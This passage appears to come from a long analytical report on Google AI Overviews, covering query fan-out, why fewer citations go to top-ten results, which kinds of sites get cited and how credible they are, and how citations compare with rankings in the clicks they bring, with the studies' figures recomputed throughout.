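| 3 | Newspaper | Retailer | Gardening forum | Garden centre |

The system then has to merge the four lists. Google has not published its method, but a standard one is reciprocal rank fusion, which *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026) applies to searches with several conditions. A page earns points from every list it appears on:

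score = sum of 1 / (k + position in the list)

The constant k, commonly set to 60, limits the advantage of first place. The mowing guide is second on one list and first on another, so it scores 1/62 + 1/61, or 0.0325.

| Merged position | Page | Score | In the top ten for the original search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Garden centre | 0.0484 | Yes |
| 2 | Mowing guide | 0.0325 | No |
| 3 | University | 0.0323 | Yes |
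| 4 (tie) | Herbicide test | 0.0164 | No |
| 4 (tie) | Dandelion guide | 0.0164 | No |
| 6 (tie) | Newspaper | 0.0159 | Yes |
| 6 (tie) | Retailer | 0.0159 | No |
| 6 (tie) | Gardening forum | 0.0159 | No |

If the overview cites the first five pages, 40% of its citations are to top-ten pages. It then cites the mowing guide, which doesn't rank for the original query, but not the newspaper, which ranks third.

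The result depends on the merging rule. If Google gave the original search three times the weight of each sub-query, the newspaper would move up to third place and the share would be 60%. A change in this weighting could therefore lower the share even if the sub-queries stayed the same.

### What Google has confirmed

Google has confirmed that fan-out exists and that Gemini 3 improved it. Reid (2025), the head of Google Search, announced the model's arrival in AI Mode that November in *Google Search with Gemini 3*. She wrote that fan-out was "getting a major upgrade" and could now run "even more searches" and find pages it might have missed before. She added that Search would keep using faster models for simpler tasks. Google made Gemini 3 the default for overviews two months later, but did not mention fan-out in that announcement.

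Robby Stein, a vice-president of product for Search, has said that fan-out is active in AI Mode, the slower Deep Search feature and some AI Overviews, according to Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode*. In March 2026, Search Engine Roundtable reported him as saying that Google adds link cards for the most trusted sources matching the sub-queries. This supports Linehan's general idea that sub-queries influence which links appear, but it does not explain how Google combines the lists.

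According to *Query Fan-Out*, a reference page on Hartzer.it.com, Google staff have given only two figures for the number of searches, and any more precise number comes from outside the company. Reid said in May 2025 that Deep Search could run hundreds of searches, and the engineering director Dounia Berrada said in March 2026 that AI Mode runs about a dozen. Neither remark was about AI Overviews.

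### More sub-queries or broader ones

The Gemini API, through which developers use Google's models, returns the searches that the model ran, so outsiders can count the sub-queries. Seer Interactive's *Initial Research* used the API to count them in the week of Gemini 3's release. The agency sent 501 prompts from several industries and required the model to search the web each time. Gemini 3 ran an average of 10.7 sub-queries per prompt (range 3 to 28), compared with 6.01 for Gemini 2.5.

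An increase of 78% sounds large enough to explain a big fall in the top-ten share, but a simple model suggests otherwise. Suppose an overview takes the same number of citations from the original results as from each sub-query's results, and that all those from the original results are in the top ten. If there are n sub-queries, and a proportion v of the citations from them also rank in the top ten for the original search, then:

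top-ten share = (1 + nv) / (1 + n)

| Sub-queries (n) | Share when v is 72% | Share when v is 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 6.01 | 76% | 42% |
| 10.7 | 74% | 38% |

Raising the number of sub-queries per search from Gemini 2.5's average to Gemini 3's lowers the share by only two to four points, because most citations already came from sub-queries. For the share to fall from 76% to 38%, the sub-queries would also have to become much broader, so that their results overlapped far less with those of the original query. The number of sub-queries would matter more if overviews had previously run very few. With v at 32%, an average of about half a sub-query per search would give a share of 76%.

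Seer's data do not show whether the sub-queries became broader. The agency found that 26.4% of Gemini 3's sub-queries named a brand and 21.3% included a year, but it did not check how much the sub-queries' results overlapped with those for the original prompts.

The counts also vary with the model and the prompts. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas found that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a smaller and newer model, wrote only about three sub-queries per question. Google chooses a model based on the difficulty of the search, so the average for overviews could be well below 10.7. Nobody has published a comparison of the sub-queries behind AI Overviews before and after January 2026.

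### Ahrefs' test in July 2025

Ahrefs had already looked for signs of fan-out in its first study. Linehan reasoned that sub-queries are detailed and come in many variants, so pages cited because of them should rank for more keywords, and for longer ones. She compared cited pages in positions 11 to 100 with those in the top ten and found that the lower-ranking pages ranked for fewer and shorter keywords.

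| Average for cited pages | Top ten | Positions 11 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of keywords the page ranks for | 1,020 | 887 |
| Length of those keywords | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Length of the page's top keyword | 8.5 | 7.7 |

Linehan concluded that this "doesn't neatly fit" the expected profile and suggested that freshness, user preferences and other factors were involved. In March 2026 she named fan-out as the likely cause of the fall without repeating the test or mentioning its result.

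The test was too indirect to provide strong evidence for or against the fan-out explanation. Pages in the top ten are often strong pages on large sites, which rank for many keywords whether or not Google uses fan-out. A page about pulling up dandelions might rank for very few keywords and still be the best result for one sub-query. Keyword databases would also miss many sub-queries, since 95% of those in Seer's sample had no recorded search volume. And the comparison left out the 14.4% of citations that went to pages outside the top 100, where fan-out should be easiest to detect.

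### Surfer's reconstructed sub-queries

Surfer tested the idea more directly in Hardwick's *Ranking for Multiple Fan-Out Queries Dramatically Increases Your Chances of Getting Cited*. Hardwick started with 10,000 keywords, 76% of which produced an overview. He had Gemini generate 33,000 sub-queries for them, about four per overview, and collected the top ten results for each keyword and sub-query. The article is dated 6 December 2025, before Gemini 3 became the default.

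Pages that ranked for more sub-queries were more likely to be cited. The Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, was 0.77, where 1 is a perfect match. Hardwick also reported that a page ranking for both the main query and a sub-query was 161% more likely to be cited than one ranking only for the main query.

Of all the pages cited, 67.8% did not rank in the top ten for the main query or any of the sub-queries. Hardwick's percentages for the other groups are shares of only the remaining 32.2%, so the last column below converts them to shares of all citations.

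| Where the cited page was in the top ten | Share of ranking citations | Share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| Main query and at least one sub-query | 51.2% | 16.5% |
| Sub-queries only | 29.2% | 9.4% |
| Main query only | 19.6% | 6.3% |
| Neither | – | 67.8% |

The top-ten share for the main query was therefore about 23%. Including the sub-queries raised it to 32%, which accounts for only about one in eight of the citations from outside the main query's top ten. Hardwick acknowledged that some of the others may have ranked eleventh or lower for a sub-query. Search Engine Land's *AI Overview fan-out rankings boost citation odds by 161%* made the result look much stronger by reporting the 51% as a share of all citations.

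The 161% comes from dividing 51.2 by 19.6. This compares the number of citations in two groups without considering how many pages each group contained, so it does not measure a difference in likelihood. If 2.6 times as many pages ranked for both kinds of query as for the main query alone, every page could have had the same chance of being cited.

Hardwick's claim that ranking only for sub-queries makes a citation 49% more likely than ranking only for the main query has the same problem, and the true difference could easily go the other way. Four sub-queries have up to 40 top-ten places between them, while the main query has ten. If, for a typical search, 20 pages rank only for sub-queries and five only for the main query, Hardwick's shares would mean that each of the 20 was cited about 37% as often as each of the five.

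Hardwick also reported separately on the three citations visible without clicking "Show all". Of these, 54.1% ranked for the main query or a sub-query, compared with 32.2% of all citations. This is direct evidence that the most visible links rank better than the rest, which matters because Ahrefs counted only three links in its first study. If the same ratio of 1.68 applied to Ahrefs' March data, counting three links per overview would give a top-ten share of about 64% instead of 38%. This estimate is rough because Hardwick's percentages include rankings for sub-queries and come from different searches.

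### Why ranking for sub-queries predicts citations

A page can rank for many sub-queries because it is a good page on the subject. In the lawn example, the garden centre's guide appears on three of the four lists. Google might cite the guide because it appears on those lists, or because it is thorough and ranks first for the original search. The correlation would be high in both cases.

Sub-queries also tend to resemble the original search. Sadowski's *AI Search Study* for Surfer analysed 1,600 runs of keywords and prompts, using Gemini as a substitute for AI Overviews. Most sub-queries had a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.95 with the original, where 1 means the same meaning, and quite a few repeated it. In the top 20 results, 84% of sub-queries shared at least one page with the original search and 56% shared five.

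As a control, researchers could take related searches that Gemini did not generate, such as questions typed by real users, and check whether ranking for those predicts citations equally well. If it did, Surfer's correlation would reflect broad relevance rather than fan-out. Neither Hardwick nor Sadowski reports such a comparison.

### How closely the substitute matches an overview

Even the same model rarely writes the same sub-queries twice. Sadowski found that only about 27% stayed the same from one run to the next and that 66% appeared only once. Gemini usually wrote two to four, and sometimes none. A list generated later is therefore likely to miss most of the sub-queries Google used for the overview.

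This means Surfer's study may understate the role of fan-out. If its list captured 27% of the real sub-queries, and only those led to the 9.4% of citations that ranked for sub-queries alone, the full list might account for about 35% of citations. That estimate is generous because different sub-queries often return the same pages. Even so, adding the 23% in the main top ten would leave about 42% of citations unexplained.

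Chen and Koudas avoided this problem by recording the sub-queries from the same API runs as the citations. They replayed 651 questions about home internet services and collected Google's public results within two days. Only 5.6% of the pages Gemini cited were in the top ten for its own sub-queries, and 93% were missing from the top 50. If overviews worked the same way, ranking for sub-queries would explain very few of their citations.

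But overviews probably don't work the same way. At most 0.6% of the pages cited through the APIs were in Google's top ten for the questions as asked, while studies of AI Overviews have mostly found shares between 17% and 40%. The commercial questions and the small model might explain some of the difference, but it is large enough to cast doubt on using the API as a substitute for AI Overviews. The same doubt applies to Surfer's sub-queries and Seer's counts.

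### A separate ranking for AI models

One possible reason for the low overlap is that AI Overviews may draw on a different ranking from the public results. In the American antitrust case against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) found that Google grounds its Gemini models with a technology called FastSearch, which retrieves fewer documents than ordinary Search and returns a short ranked list more quickly, but at lower quality. A page could rank third in FastSearch and thirtieth in the public results for the same query, so a low share of citations from the top ten could occur without any sub-queries.

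The court was writing about Gemini models in general, but Search Engine Journal's *Google Antitrust Case* treated this as proof that AI Overviews use FastSearch. Elsewhere in the opinion, the court quoted an expert witness who said that overviews summarise "the search results that come back". PPC Land reported in 2026 that experiments by the agency DEJAN suggested that AI Mode uses FastSearch as its source, but AI Mode may use different techniques from overviews.

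FastSearch was already in use by September 2025, so its existence alone can't explain a later fall. Google would have had to start using it for overviews, or use it more, between the two Ahrefs studies.

### Passages, search features and videos

Google may also choose links by comparing individual passages with the statements in an overview. Its guide says that Search can "show the relevant piece" of a page that covers several topics. iPullRank's *How AI Search Platforms Expand Queries with Fan-Out* connects this to a Google patent called "Thematic Search", which describes both sub-queries and passage extraction. Google has not confirmed that overviews use the patented method.

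Chen and Koudas found some evidence that passages matter. They compared pages on the same website and measured how closely each page's best-matching paragraph resembled any of their questions. A match one standard deviation closer was associated with 7.8% more citations from Gemini. The association is modest and equally consistent with fan-out, since a page with a closely matching paragraph may also rank higher for a sub-query.

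Search features provide another route. In Ahrefs' two tests, excluding them raised the share of citations from outside the top 100 by 5.7 points. Videos only partly overlap with this group. Linehan reported that YouTube made up 18.2% of the cited pages outside the top 100, or 5.6% of all citations. These figures match the test that included search features (18.2% of 31.0% is 5.6%), so the videos apparently didn't appear even in the results page's video rows. Search features and unranked YouTube videos together account for about 11 of the 37 points outside the organic top 100.

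Google's AI search products cite video and community sites far more than chatbots do. Pagadala (2026), in *User First Intelligence*, examined October 2026 data from Ahrefs' Brand Radar on answers that named or cited large American companies. These sites received a median of 21% of citations in AI Overviews and AI Mode, but between 0.6% and 9.2% in ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini. Since the Gemini chatbot cites them much less often, the higher rate probably comes from how Google Search finds or selects sources. Experiments with Gemini alone could therefore miss it.

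A preference for videos can lower the top-ten share, but it would cause a fall only if it grew. According to Linehan, YouTube's citations in overviews increased by 34% in the six months before March 2026. If unranked videos' share of all citations grew at the same rate, it rose from about 4.2% to 5.6%. That would account for 1.4 points of the 38-point difference between the Ahrefs studies.

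## What kinds of pages are cited from outside the top results

Of the sites that gain from citations to pages outside the top results, YouTube is the best documented. Studies disagree about whether the cited sites are less credible, mainly because they compare those sites with different parts of the results page.

### YouTube's share

In the second Ahrefs study, YouTube videos that did not rank in the top 100 made up 5.6% of all citations. Search Engine Journal reported this as YouTube's share of all citations, but YouTube's full share also includes videos that ranked in the top 100, and Linehan did not publish a figure for those.

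Including YouTube videos that do rank could nearly double YouTube's share of all citations in Ahrefs' data. That share would match the 10.74% in SE Ranking's February 2026 data if YouTube also received 7.4% of the citations that went to ranking pages.

Other estimates of YouTube's share of citations vary with the searches studied. Xu and colleagues found that YouTube received 5.49% of citations for trending American searches, more than any other site. YouTube was also the most-cited site in an SE Ranking study of over 50,000 German health searches, with 4.43% of citations, according to eWEEK's *YouTube Leads Google AI Overviews Citations for Health Queries* (2026).

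The tracking company Omnia examined about 3.5 million citations and found that YouTube's share rose from under 1.5% in July to just over 3% by mid-September, then stayed between 3% and 4.5%. The article gives no year, but if this was 2025, the growth began months before Gemini 3.

Ahrefs' list of the most-cited sites for November 2026 appears to show a much larger share. Ong gives YouTube 24.5%, Reddit 18.1% and Facebook 12.4%. However, these are shares of the citations that went to the top 50 sites, not of all citations. In Xu's data, the 50 most-cited sites received 48.3% of all citations. If the same was true of Ahrefs' data, the real shares would be about half as large:

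| Site | Share of the top 50's citations | Approximate share of all citations |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 24.5% | 12% |
| Reddit | 18.1% | 9% |
| Facebook | 12.4% | 6% |

The conversion is rough because citations may be distributed differently for Xu's trending searches. Monthly figures also fluctuate. YouTube citations fell 11% from October to November, and Reddit citations fell 21%.

Readers can infer little about a source's quality from its being on YouTube, because anyone can publish there. Zha and Chang (2026), in *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?*, collected overviews for health searches in May 2026. In the United States, YouTube was the most-cited site, ahead of the Mayo Clinic and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They also listed the 11 most-cited channels for English searches in all the countries they covered. Six belonged to hospitals or health systems, such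 as Mass General Brigham, and these received 229 of the 343 citations on the list. But the list included the Infographics Show, a general-interest channel. It leaves out less-cited channels, which could be better or worse.

### Social media and forums

Reddit is among the most cited sites in AI Overviews, yet it appears less often there than in the ordinary results. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) sent Google 11,000 real searches from a public collection and recorded how often each site appeared.

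| Site | Searches with the site in the organic results | Searches with the site cited in the overview |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 81% | 28% |
| Reddit | 42% | 7% |
| Facebook | 36% | 10% |
| Quora | 24% | 8% |

An overview appeared for 57.8% of the searches. If the last column is a percentage of all searches, the rates among searches with an overview would be about 1.7 times as high, and Reddit's would be 12%. Every site in the table would still appear less often in overviews than in the organic results. Overall, social media and forums supplied 8.5% of citations and 13.4% of organic results.

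The Pew Research Center found a smaller difference in 2025. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit together supplied 15% of overview citations and 17% of ordinary links, according to Fortune (2025). In Xu's data, user-generated content (posts, videos and comments that anyone can publish) made up 14.2% of citations but 41.4% of first-page links. That gap is larger partly because Xu seems to have counted rows of videos and social media posts as part of the first page, while Huang and colleagues left them out of their organic results.

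An overview's text may draw on social media and forums even less than its links suggest. Huang and colleagues compared AI summaries with the pages they cited and found that the summaries under-represented content from these sources by up to 22 percentage points.

Grossman and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited YouTube and google.com for more searches than the organic results listed them, while the reverse was true of most other large sites. Zha and Chang see YouTube's lead as vertical integration, in which Google sends readers to another service owned by its parent company, Alphabet, which can earn advertising revenue there. A general preference for video would produce much the same pattern, since so much online video is on YouTube. Some of the lead may also come from videos that Google already showed in a separate row, which the organic list leaves out.

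Xu and colleagues found that only 3.4% of the citations absent from the first page were user-generated, compared with 18.5% of those present. Yet Ahrefs found that YouTube alone supplied 18.2% of citations outside the top 100. The apparent conflict probably arises because Xu and colleagues matched websites, so a cited video counted as present if any YouTube link appeared on the first page, while Ahrefs looked for that exact video.

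### Large sites, small sites and institutions

Grossman and colleagues also tested which kinds of sites were more likely to appear in overviews than in the organic results. Government, educational and popular sites were less likely to appear in overviews, and sites with security threats were not significantly more likely to.

Popular sites had a slightly smaller share of citations than of organic results, and the gap was much larger in first position. Overall, the 1,000 most popular sites supplied 37.8% of organic results and 36.5% of citations. In first position, they supplied 52.7% of organic results and 40.0% of citations.

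Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found the opposite in *The Rise of AI Search*, with overviews citing the 1,000 most popular sites more often than traditional search did and little-known sites less often. They ranked sites by traffic on Cisco's network, while Grossman's team used Tranco, a ranking designed for research. They also sent English searches from 243 countries, while Grossman's main sample simulated a single American location. Either difference could affect the result when the gap between overviews and organic results is as small as 1.3 points.

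In Xu's data, citations were also spread more widely across sites than first-page links were. The five most common sites supplied 47.0% of first-page links but 20.0% of citations, and 42.9% of citations went to sites outside the 100 most cited. The difference is partly due to the large number of social and video links on Xu's first pages.

Some publishers, including The New York Times and Yelp, use the Google-Extended setting to keep their content out of Gemini's training and answers. These sites also had fewer citations in AI Overviews than their organic results would suggest. Google says the setting does not affect AI Overviews. The study can't show that the setting caused the difference, because sites that use it may differ in other ways.

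Some of the increase in citations from outside the top results may go to pages written by AI. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied searches about subjects such as health and money, where bad information can do serious harm. Overviews cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers allowed for rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not among the retrieved search results. The finding depends on identifying AI-written text correctly, which is difficult.

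### Are the cited sites less credible?

Xu and colleagues found that cited sites were more credible than the other links on the page. They measured credibility with PC1, a scale from 0 to 1 that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, The New York Times 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. Citations averaged 0.732 and first-page links 0.611. Citations that didn't appear on the first page scored slightly higher than those that did, at about 0.76 compared with 0.72.

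The advantage shrinks or reverses when the comparison includes only the first one to five links. The full first page has a low average score largely because it contains many social media links. For example, if 40% of the scored links had Facebook's score and the rest averaged 0.75, the average would be 0.61, almost exactly what the researchers found. An overview can score above that average by citing fewer social media posts, without choosing better news sites or reference works.

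Xu and colleagues tried three other scales, each time using only links that PC1 also covered. One comes from Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which rates media outlets. The Lasser scale averages earlier ratings, and the Burdisso scale estimates reliability from the links between news sites. A positive difference means the citations scored higher.

| Scale | Difference on this scale | Difference on PC1, same links | First-page average on PC1, same links |
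|---|---|---|---|
| MBFC | +0.106 | +0.133 | 0.608 |
| Lasser | +0.013 | +0.008 | 0.827 |
| Burdisso | −0.007 (not significant) | +0.005 | 0.786 |

For the links that the Lasser and Burdisso scales cover, the first-page average on PC1 is about 0.8 instead of 0.6. These scales must therefore leave out many low-scoring sites, probably including social platforms. Without those sites, the citations' advantage almost disappears even on PC1, so the choice of sites to score matters more here than the choice of scale.

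Aral and colleagues also used MBFC ratings but found that overviews cited more low-credibility sites than traditional search did. Since Xu's team found a clear advantage with MBFC ratings, the rating organisation can't be the reason for the disagreement. Several other differences could be:

- MBFC ratings covered only 18.7% of the cited sites and 20.8% of the traditional results in Aral's data, so the finding says nothing about the other four-fifths.
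- Aral's "low credibility" group combines MBFC's medium and low ratings.
- Aral's searches came mostly from older public collections of questions, while Xu's were trending topics in the United States.
- Aral and colleagues collected their data in late 2024 and in 2025, before Gemini 3. Google may have changed its choice of sources by the spring of 2026, when Xu's team collected theirs.

In Grossman's results for searches about American politicians, 11.4% of the cited sources with an MBFC rating had a medium or low rating, compared with 10.6% of the organic results, a difference of less than one point. Only 0.5% of the cited sources and 0.2% of the organic results had a low rating, so calling the whole group "low credibility" would make both kinds of source look much worse than they are.

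### Health sources

For health questions, Agnoli and colleagues compared overview citations with the top five organic results and found a shift from hospitals and public health services towards commercial publishers. Judging by the counts, part of this shift comes from the overviews' longer lists of citations.

| Site | Overview citations | Top-five results |
|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Clinic | 1,119 (4.7%) | 1,158 (8.0%) |
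| Mayo Clinic | 929 (3.9%) | 839 (5.8%) |
| CDC | 689 (2.9%) | 495 (3.4%) |
| NHS | 364 (1.5%) | 442 (3.1%) |
| WebMD | 471 (2.0%) | 200 (1.4%) |
| Healthline | 416 (1.8%) | 181 (1.3%) |

AI Overviews cited the Mayo Clinic and the CDC more often than the top five results included them, and the Cleveland Clinic almost as often. These institutions mostly kept their links, but they made up a smaller share of Overview citations than of the top five results because Overviews cited more sites. The same may have happened to top-ten pages in the Ahrefs data. The NHS, however, lost links. WebMD and Healthline more than doubled their counts, but their combined share rose by only about one percentage point, so most of the share that the institutions lost went to other sites.

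The researchers also scored pages on six criteria, such as whether the page named a qualified author, disclosed conflicts of interest and gave a date. The cited pages scored lower on four criteria and about the same on the other two. The largest difference was 0.19 standard deviations, which is usually considered small. The researchers did not include videos in the comparison, so it leaves out YouTube, the most-cited health source in Zha and Chang's data.

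The table below sets out the four credibility comparisons.

| Study | Searches | Citations compared with | What the researchers rated | Cited sources were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending, United States | The full first page | Websites | More credible |
| Aral and colleagues | Public collections, 243 countries | Traditional first-page results | Websites, about a fifth of them | Less credible |
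| Grossman and colleagues | American politicians | Organic results on the first page | Websites, about half of them | Slightly less credible |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Top five, without videos | Individual pages | Slightly lower on four of six criteria |

The most useful comparison depends on what readers would have read without the overview. Agnoli and colleagues chose the top five results because earlier research suggests that people rarely look further down. For readers who stop there, the cited sources are probably slightly less authoritative than the pages they would otherwise have opened. Xu's comparison with the full page includes many links that these readers would never have reached.

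### Whether the cited pages support the text

A credible source helps readers only if it contains the claims it is cited for. Xu and colleagues used a language model to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and check each one against the pages its overview cited. Two people reviewed a sample of 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

| Verdict | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
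| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
| Not mentioned in any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0%, the share that the researchers count as unsupported. This share was largely independent of source quality, so using better sources would not necessarily make the text more faithful to them.

The 11.0% share of unsupported claims may be too high for two reasons. First, the researchers did not collect the content of videos or social media posts, so a claim taken from a YouTube video could count as unsupported. Overviews that cited at least one such source contained 5,658 of the contradicted or missing claims. If those sources supported all of them, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%. Second, live data may have changed by the time the researchers saved the cited page, so a correct temperature from a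 weather feed might not match the page. In the climate category, which was mostly weather searches, only 48.2% of claims counted as supported.

Agnoli and colleagues found much weaker support for health questions. Their software judged that only 47.1% of the statements with a citation they could check were supported by it. Human coders were more lenient, so the researchers corrected for the software's errors. In their sample, it recognised 76.1% of the supported statements and 90.9% of the unsupported ones, which gives:

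corrected share = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 57%

The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 69%. Even the upper end is far below the 94.8% that Xu's team found for health, although that figure comes from only 74 overviews. The two studies also used very different questions, and Agnoli's were long and often clinically complex.

The two teams also defined support differently. Xu's team accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, while Agnoli's team checked only the citation attached to the statement. If an overview links a dosage to one page, but the dosage appears only on a page cited elsewhere in the overview, the claim passes Xu's test and fails Agnoli's. Agnoli's test is closer to what readers do when they check a sentence by clicking the link beside it.

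In one of Agnoli's examples, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The overview advised keeping the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice. Another 20.8% of all statements were factual claims without any citation.

A statement can be supported by its source and still be wrong if the source is wrong. Grossman and colleagues searched for the winner of a boxing match between Jake Paul and Anthony Joshua before it took place. The overview named Paul and cited several sources, but only one, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account, said he had won.

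Citations were also a poor guide to the accuracy of health answers. Agnoli and colleagues used a language model to grade the overviews against criteria written by physicians. Overviews whose citations supported more of their statements did not score noticeably higher for accuracy and completeness. Those without citations scored 40.4% of the available points, compared with 39.2% for those with citations. The researchers could not tell whether Gemini was drawing on its training or finding links after writing the answer, but in either case the list of sources would be an unreliable record of where the answer came from.

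## What a ranking and a citation are worth in visits

Publishers care about the top-ten share because they depend on visits from Google. When an AI Overview answers a question, fewer people open the ranked pages below it. A citation could make up for those lost visits, but only if readers click on it. The best evidence suggests that few do, and that a high ranking still brings far more visits than a citation.

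### An experiment that hid the overviews

For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) built a Chrome extension that could hide overviews and move the other results up. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and recorded up to two weeks of each person's browsing between 7 January and 10 February 2026. They randomly assigned 374 people to have overviews hidden, 396 to see Google as usual and 295 to be sent to AI Mode.

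The first two groups were alike at the start, and over 95% of people in each noticed no change to their results or weren't sure. Any large difference in clicks should therefore come from the overviews themselves. For searches that triggered an overview, the results were:

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
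| Clicks on ads, per search | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by 38% and increased the number of searches without a click by 33%. A June 2026 revision changed these figures to 39.8% and 34.5%, according to PPC Land. On searches without an overview, where the extension had nothing to hide, the two groups clicked about equally often. Overviews appeared on 42% of searches, so the loss across all searches was about 19%.

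The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the very top of the page. For those searches, Agarwal and Sen also counted clicks by organic position:

| Organic position | Clicks per 100 searches, overview shown | Clicks per 100 searches, overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 23 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |

The first result lost about half its clicks but still received three times as many as the second result. The revision found the loss mainly on informational searches. The effect was not statistically significant for searches aimed at reaching a particular site or buying something, though there were fewer of these searches.

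The experiment covers only American desktop users, and Agarwal and Sen recruited fewer than the roughly 1,500 people they had planned. Results may differ on phones, where an overview can fill the whole screen. The experiment's last two weeks overlapped with the switch to Gemini 3 and the bug that removed links from some overviews, which may have slightly reduced clicks on citations.

### How often people click the citations

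Agarwal and Sen counted clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the results page, so the 38% net loss already accounts for visits from citations. They later reported in ProMarket that citations in overviews produced about 8% of all clicks, but did not say whether "all clicks" covers every search or only those with an overview. The difference matters for the calculation below, which uses the revised figures of 0.37 clicks per search with the overview and 0.62 without.

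| | 8% of clicks on searches with an overview | 8% of clicks on all searches |
|---|---|---|
| Citation clicks per 100 searches with an overview | 3 | 10 |
| Share of the lost clicks that citations recovered | 11% | 29% |
| Clicks per 100 searches for each citation, if there are nine | 0.3 | 1.1 |

On either reading, citations offset less than a third of the loss. The average citation brought roughly as many visits as ranking fourth or lower, and far fewer than ranking first. These are averages, and the links visible without pressing "Show all" probably get most of the clicks.

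The Pew Research Center found even fewer clicks on citations. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed browsing by 900 American adults during March 2025. People opened a cited source in about 1% of visits to a page with an overview. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

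The 1% figure could be too low or too high. The researchers inferred clicks from the next page each person opened, and compared that page with only the first three citations, so they missed clicks on any others. But if a page was both cited and ranked, a click on its ordinary result may have counted as a click on the citation. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, up to six weeks after the searches, and by then Google may have been showing overviews for different searches.

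Chapekis and colleagues don't claim that overviews cause fewer clicks, because Google decides which searches get one. After they adjusted for the wording of the search and each person's habits, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high with an overview. Google dismissed the study for "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", but the experiment, which avoided the problem of comparing different searches, found a drop of similar size.

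### Ahrefs' 58% and the loss at Wikipedia

Ahrefs has its own estimate of lost clicks. In *AI Overviews Reduce Clicks by 58%*, Law (2026) used Search Console data to compare the average desktop click-through rate of the page in first position for 150,000 keywords that had an overview in December 2025 with the rate for 150,000 informational keywords that did not.

| | December 2023 | December 2025 |
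|---|---|---|
| Keywords without an overview | 7.6% | 3.9% |
| Keywords with an overview by 2025 | 7.3% | 1.6% |

Law assumed that, without AI Overviews, the second group's rate would have fallen in the same proportion as the first group's, to 3.7%. The actual rate was 58% below that. The same method gave losses of 51% for position 2 and 19% for position 10.

The assumption is reasonable but hard to check. Google may show overviews for searches where a short answer is enough, and clicks on those searches might have fallen faster anyway. Still, the 58% loss for the first position is close to the experiment's loss of about half.

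Law also wrote that Google now "keeps" 58 of every 100 clicks a top page could historically earn, and Ahrefs' *New Research* (2026), a press release, repeated this. That misstates the result, because the 58% is measured against the forecast for 2025, not 2023. Of every 1,000 clicks in December 2023, 216 remained two years later. By Law's method, overviews account for 298 of the lost clicks, and the other 486 were lost for reasons that also affected searches without an overview.

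Wikipedia is a test of whether being cited often protects a site. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared English articles with the same articles in other languages before and after overviews launched in the United States. In their first version, from February, they used Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese for comparison and estimated a 15% loss of daily page views. In the version that replaced it, they counted only visits from search engines, compared English with German and French, and estimated a loss of about 5%, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

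The result depends a good deal on which language is used for comparison. Japanese, which the revised version uses only as an extra check, still gives 16.5%. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google also disputes using referrals as a measure.

A 5% loss can be consistent with the experiment's 38% to 40% because it is an average over all search visits to English Wikipedia, including those from countries and searches without overviews. If one in eight visits had come from searches that now show an overview, losing 40% of those visits would lower the total by 5%. Wikipedia is among the most-cited sites in overviews, but any visits from those citations were too few to offset the loss.

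### Do citations cause the extra clicks?

The case for pursuing citations rests largely on data from Seer Interactive, a marketing agency. In 2025, the agency compared click-through rates for 3,119 informational search terms across 42 clients. When an overview cited the client, 0.70% of the client's appearances in organic results led to a click, compared with 0.52% when it did not. The claim that cited brands get 35% more organic clicks comes from this difference.

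Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers 53 brands and reports a larger gap. For every million appearances on informational searches, the brands received:

| Type of search | Organic clicks |
|---|---|
| No overview | 33,500 |
| Overview that cites the brand | 20,743 |
| Overview that does not cite the brand | 9,445 |

Cited brands got 120% more clicks than uncited ones, but 38% fewer than brands on searches without an overview. Neither comparison isolates the effect of being cited. Seer warned in 2025 that well-known brands with high click-through rates may be more likely to be cited.

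Ranking alone could produce a gap like this. Suppose citations bring no clicks, and the first result gets 12 clicks per 100 searches and the third gets 2, as in the experiment. If half of the cited pages rank first and half rank third, they average 7 clicks. If a fifth of the uncited pages rank first and the rest rank third, they average 4. The cited pages would then get 75% more clicks only because more of them rank first.

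Seer's results for transactional searches, where people want to buy something, give another reason to doubt that a citation reliably attracts clicks. On these searches the pattern reversed, and cited brands had a lower click-through rate than uncited ones, at 0.7% against 4.17% in January 2025 and 1.65% against 2.15% in December. A more likely explanation is that overviews cite brands on different searches from the ones where they leave them out.

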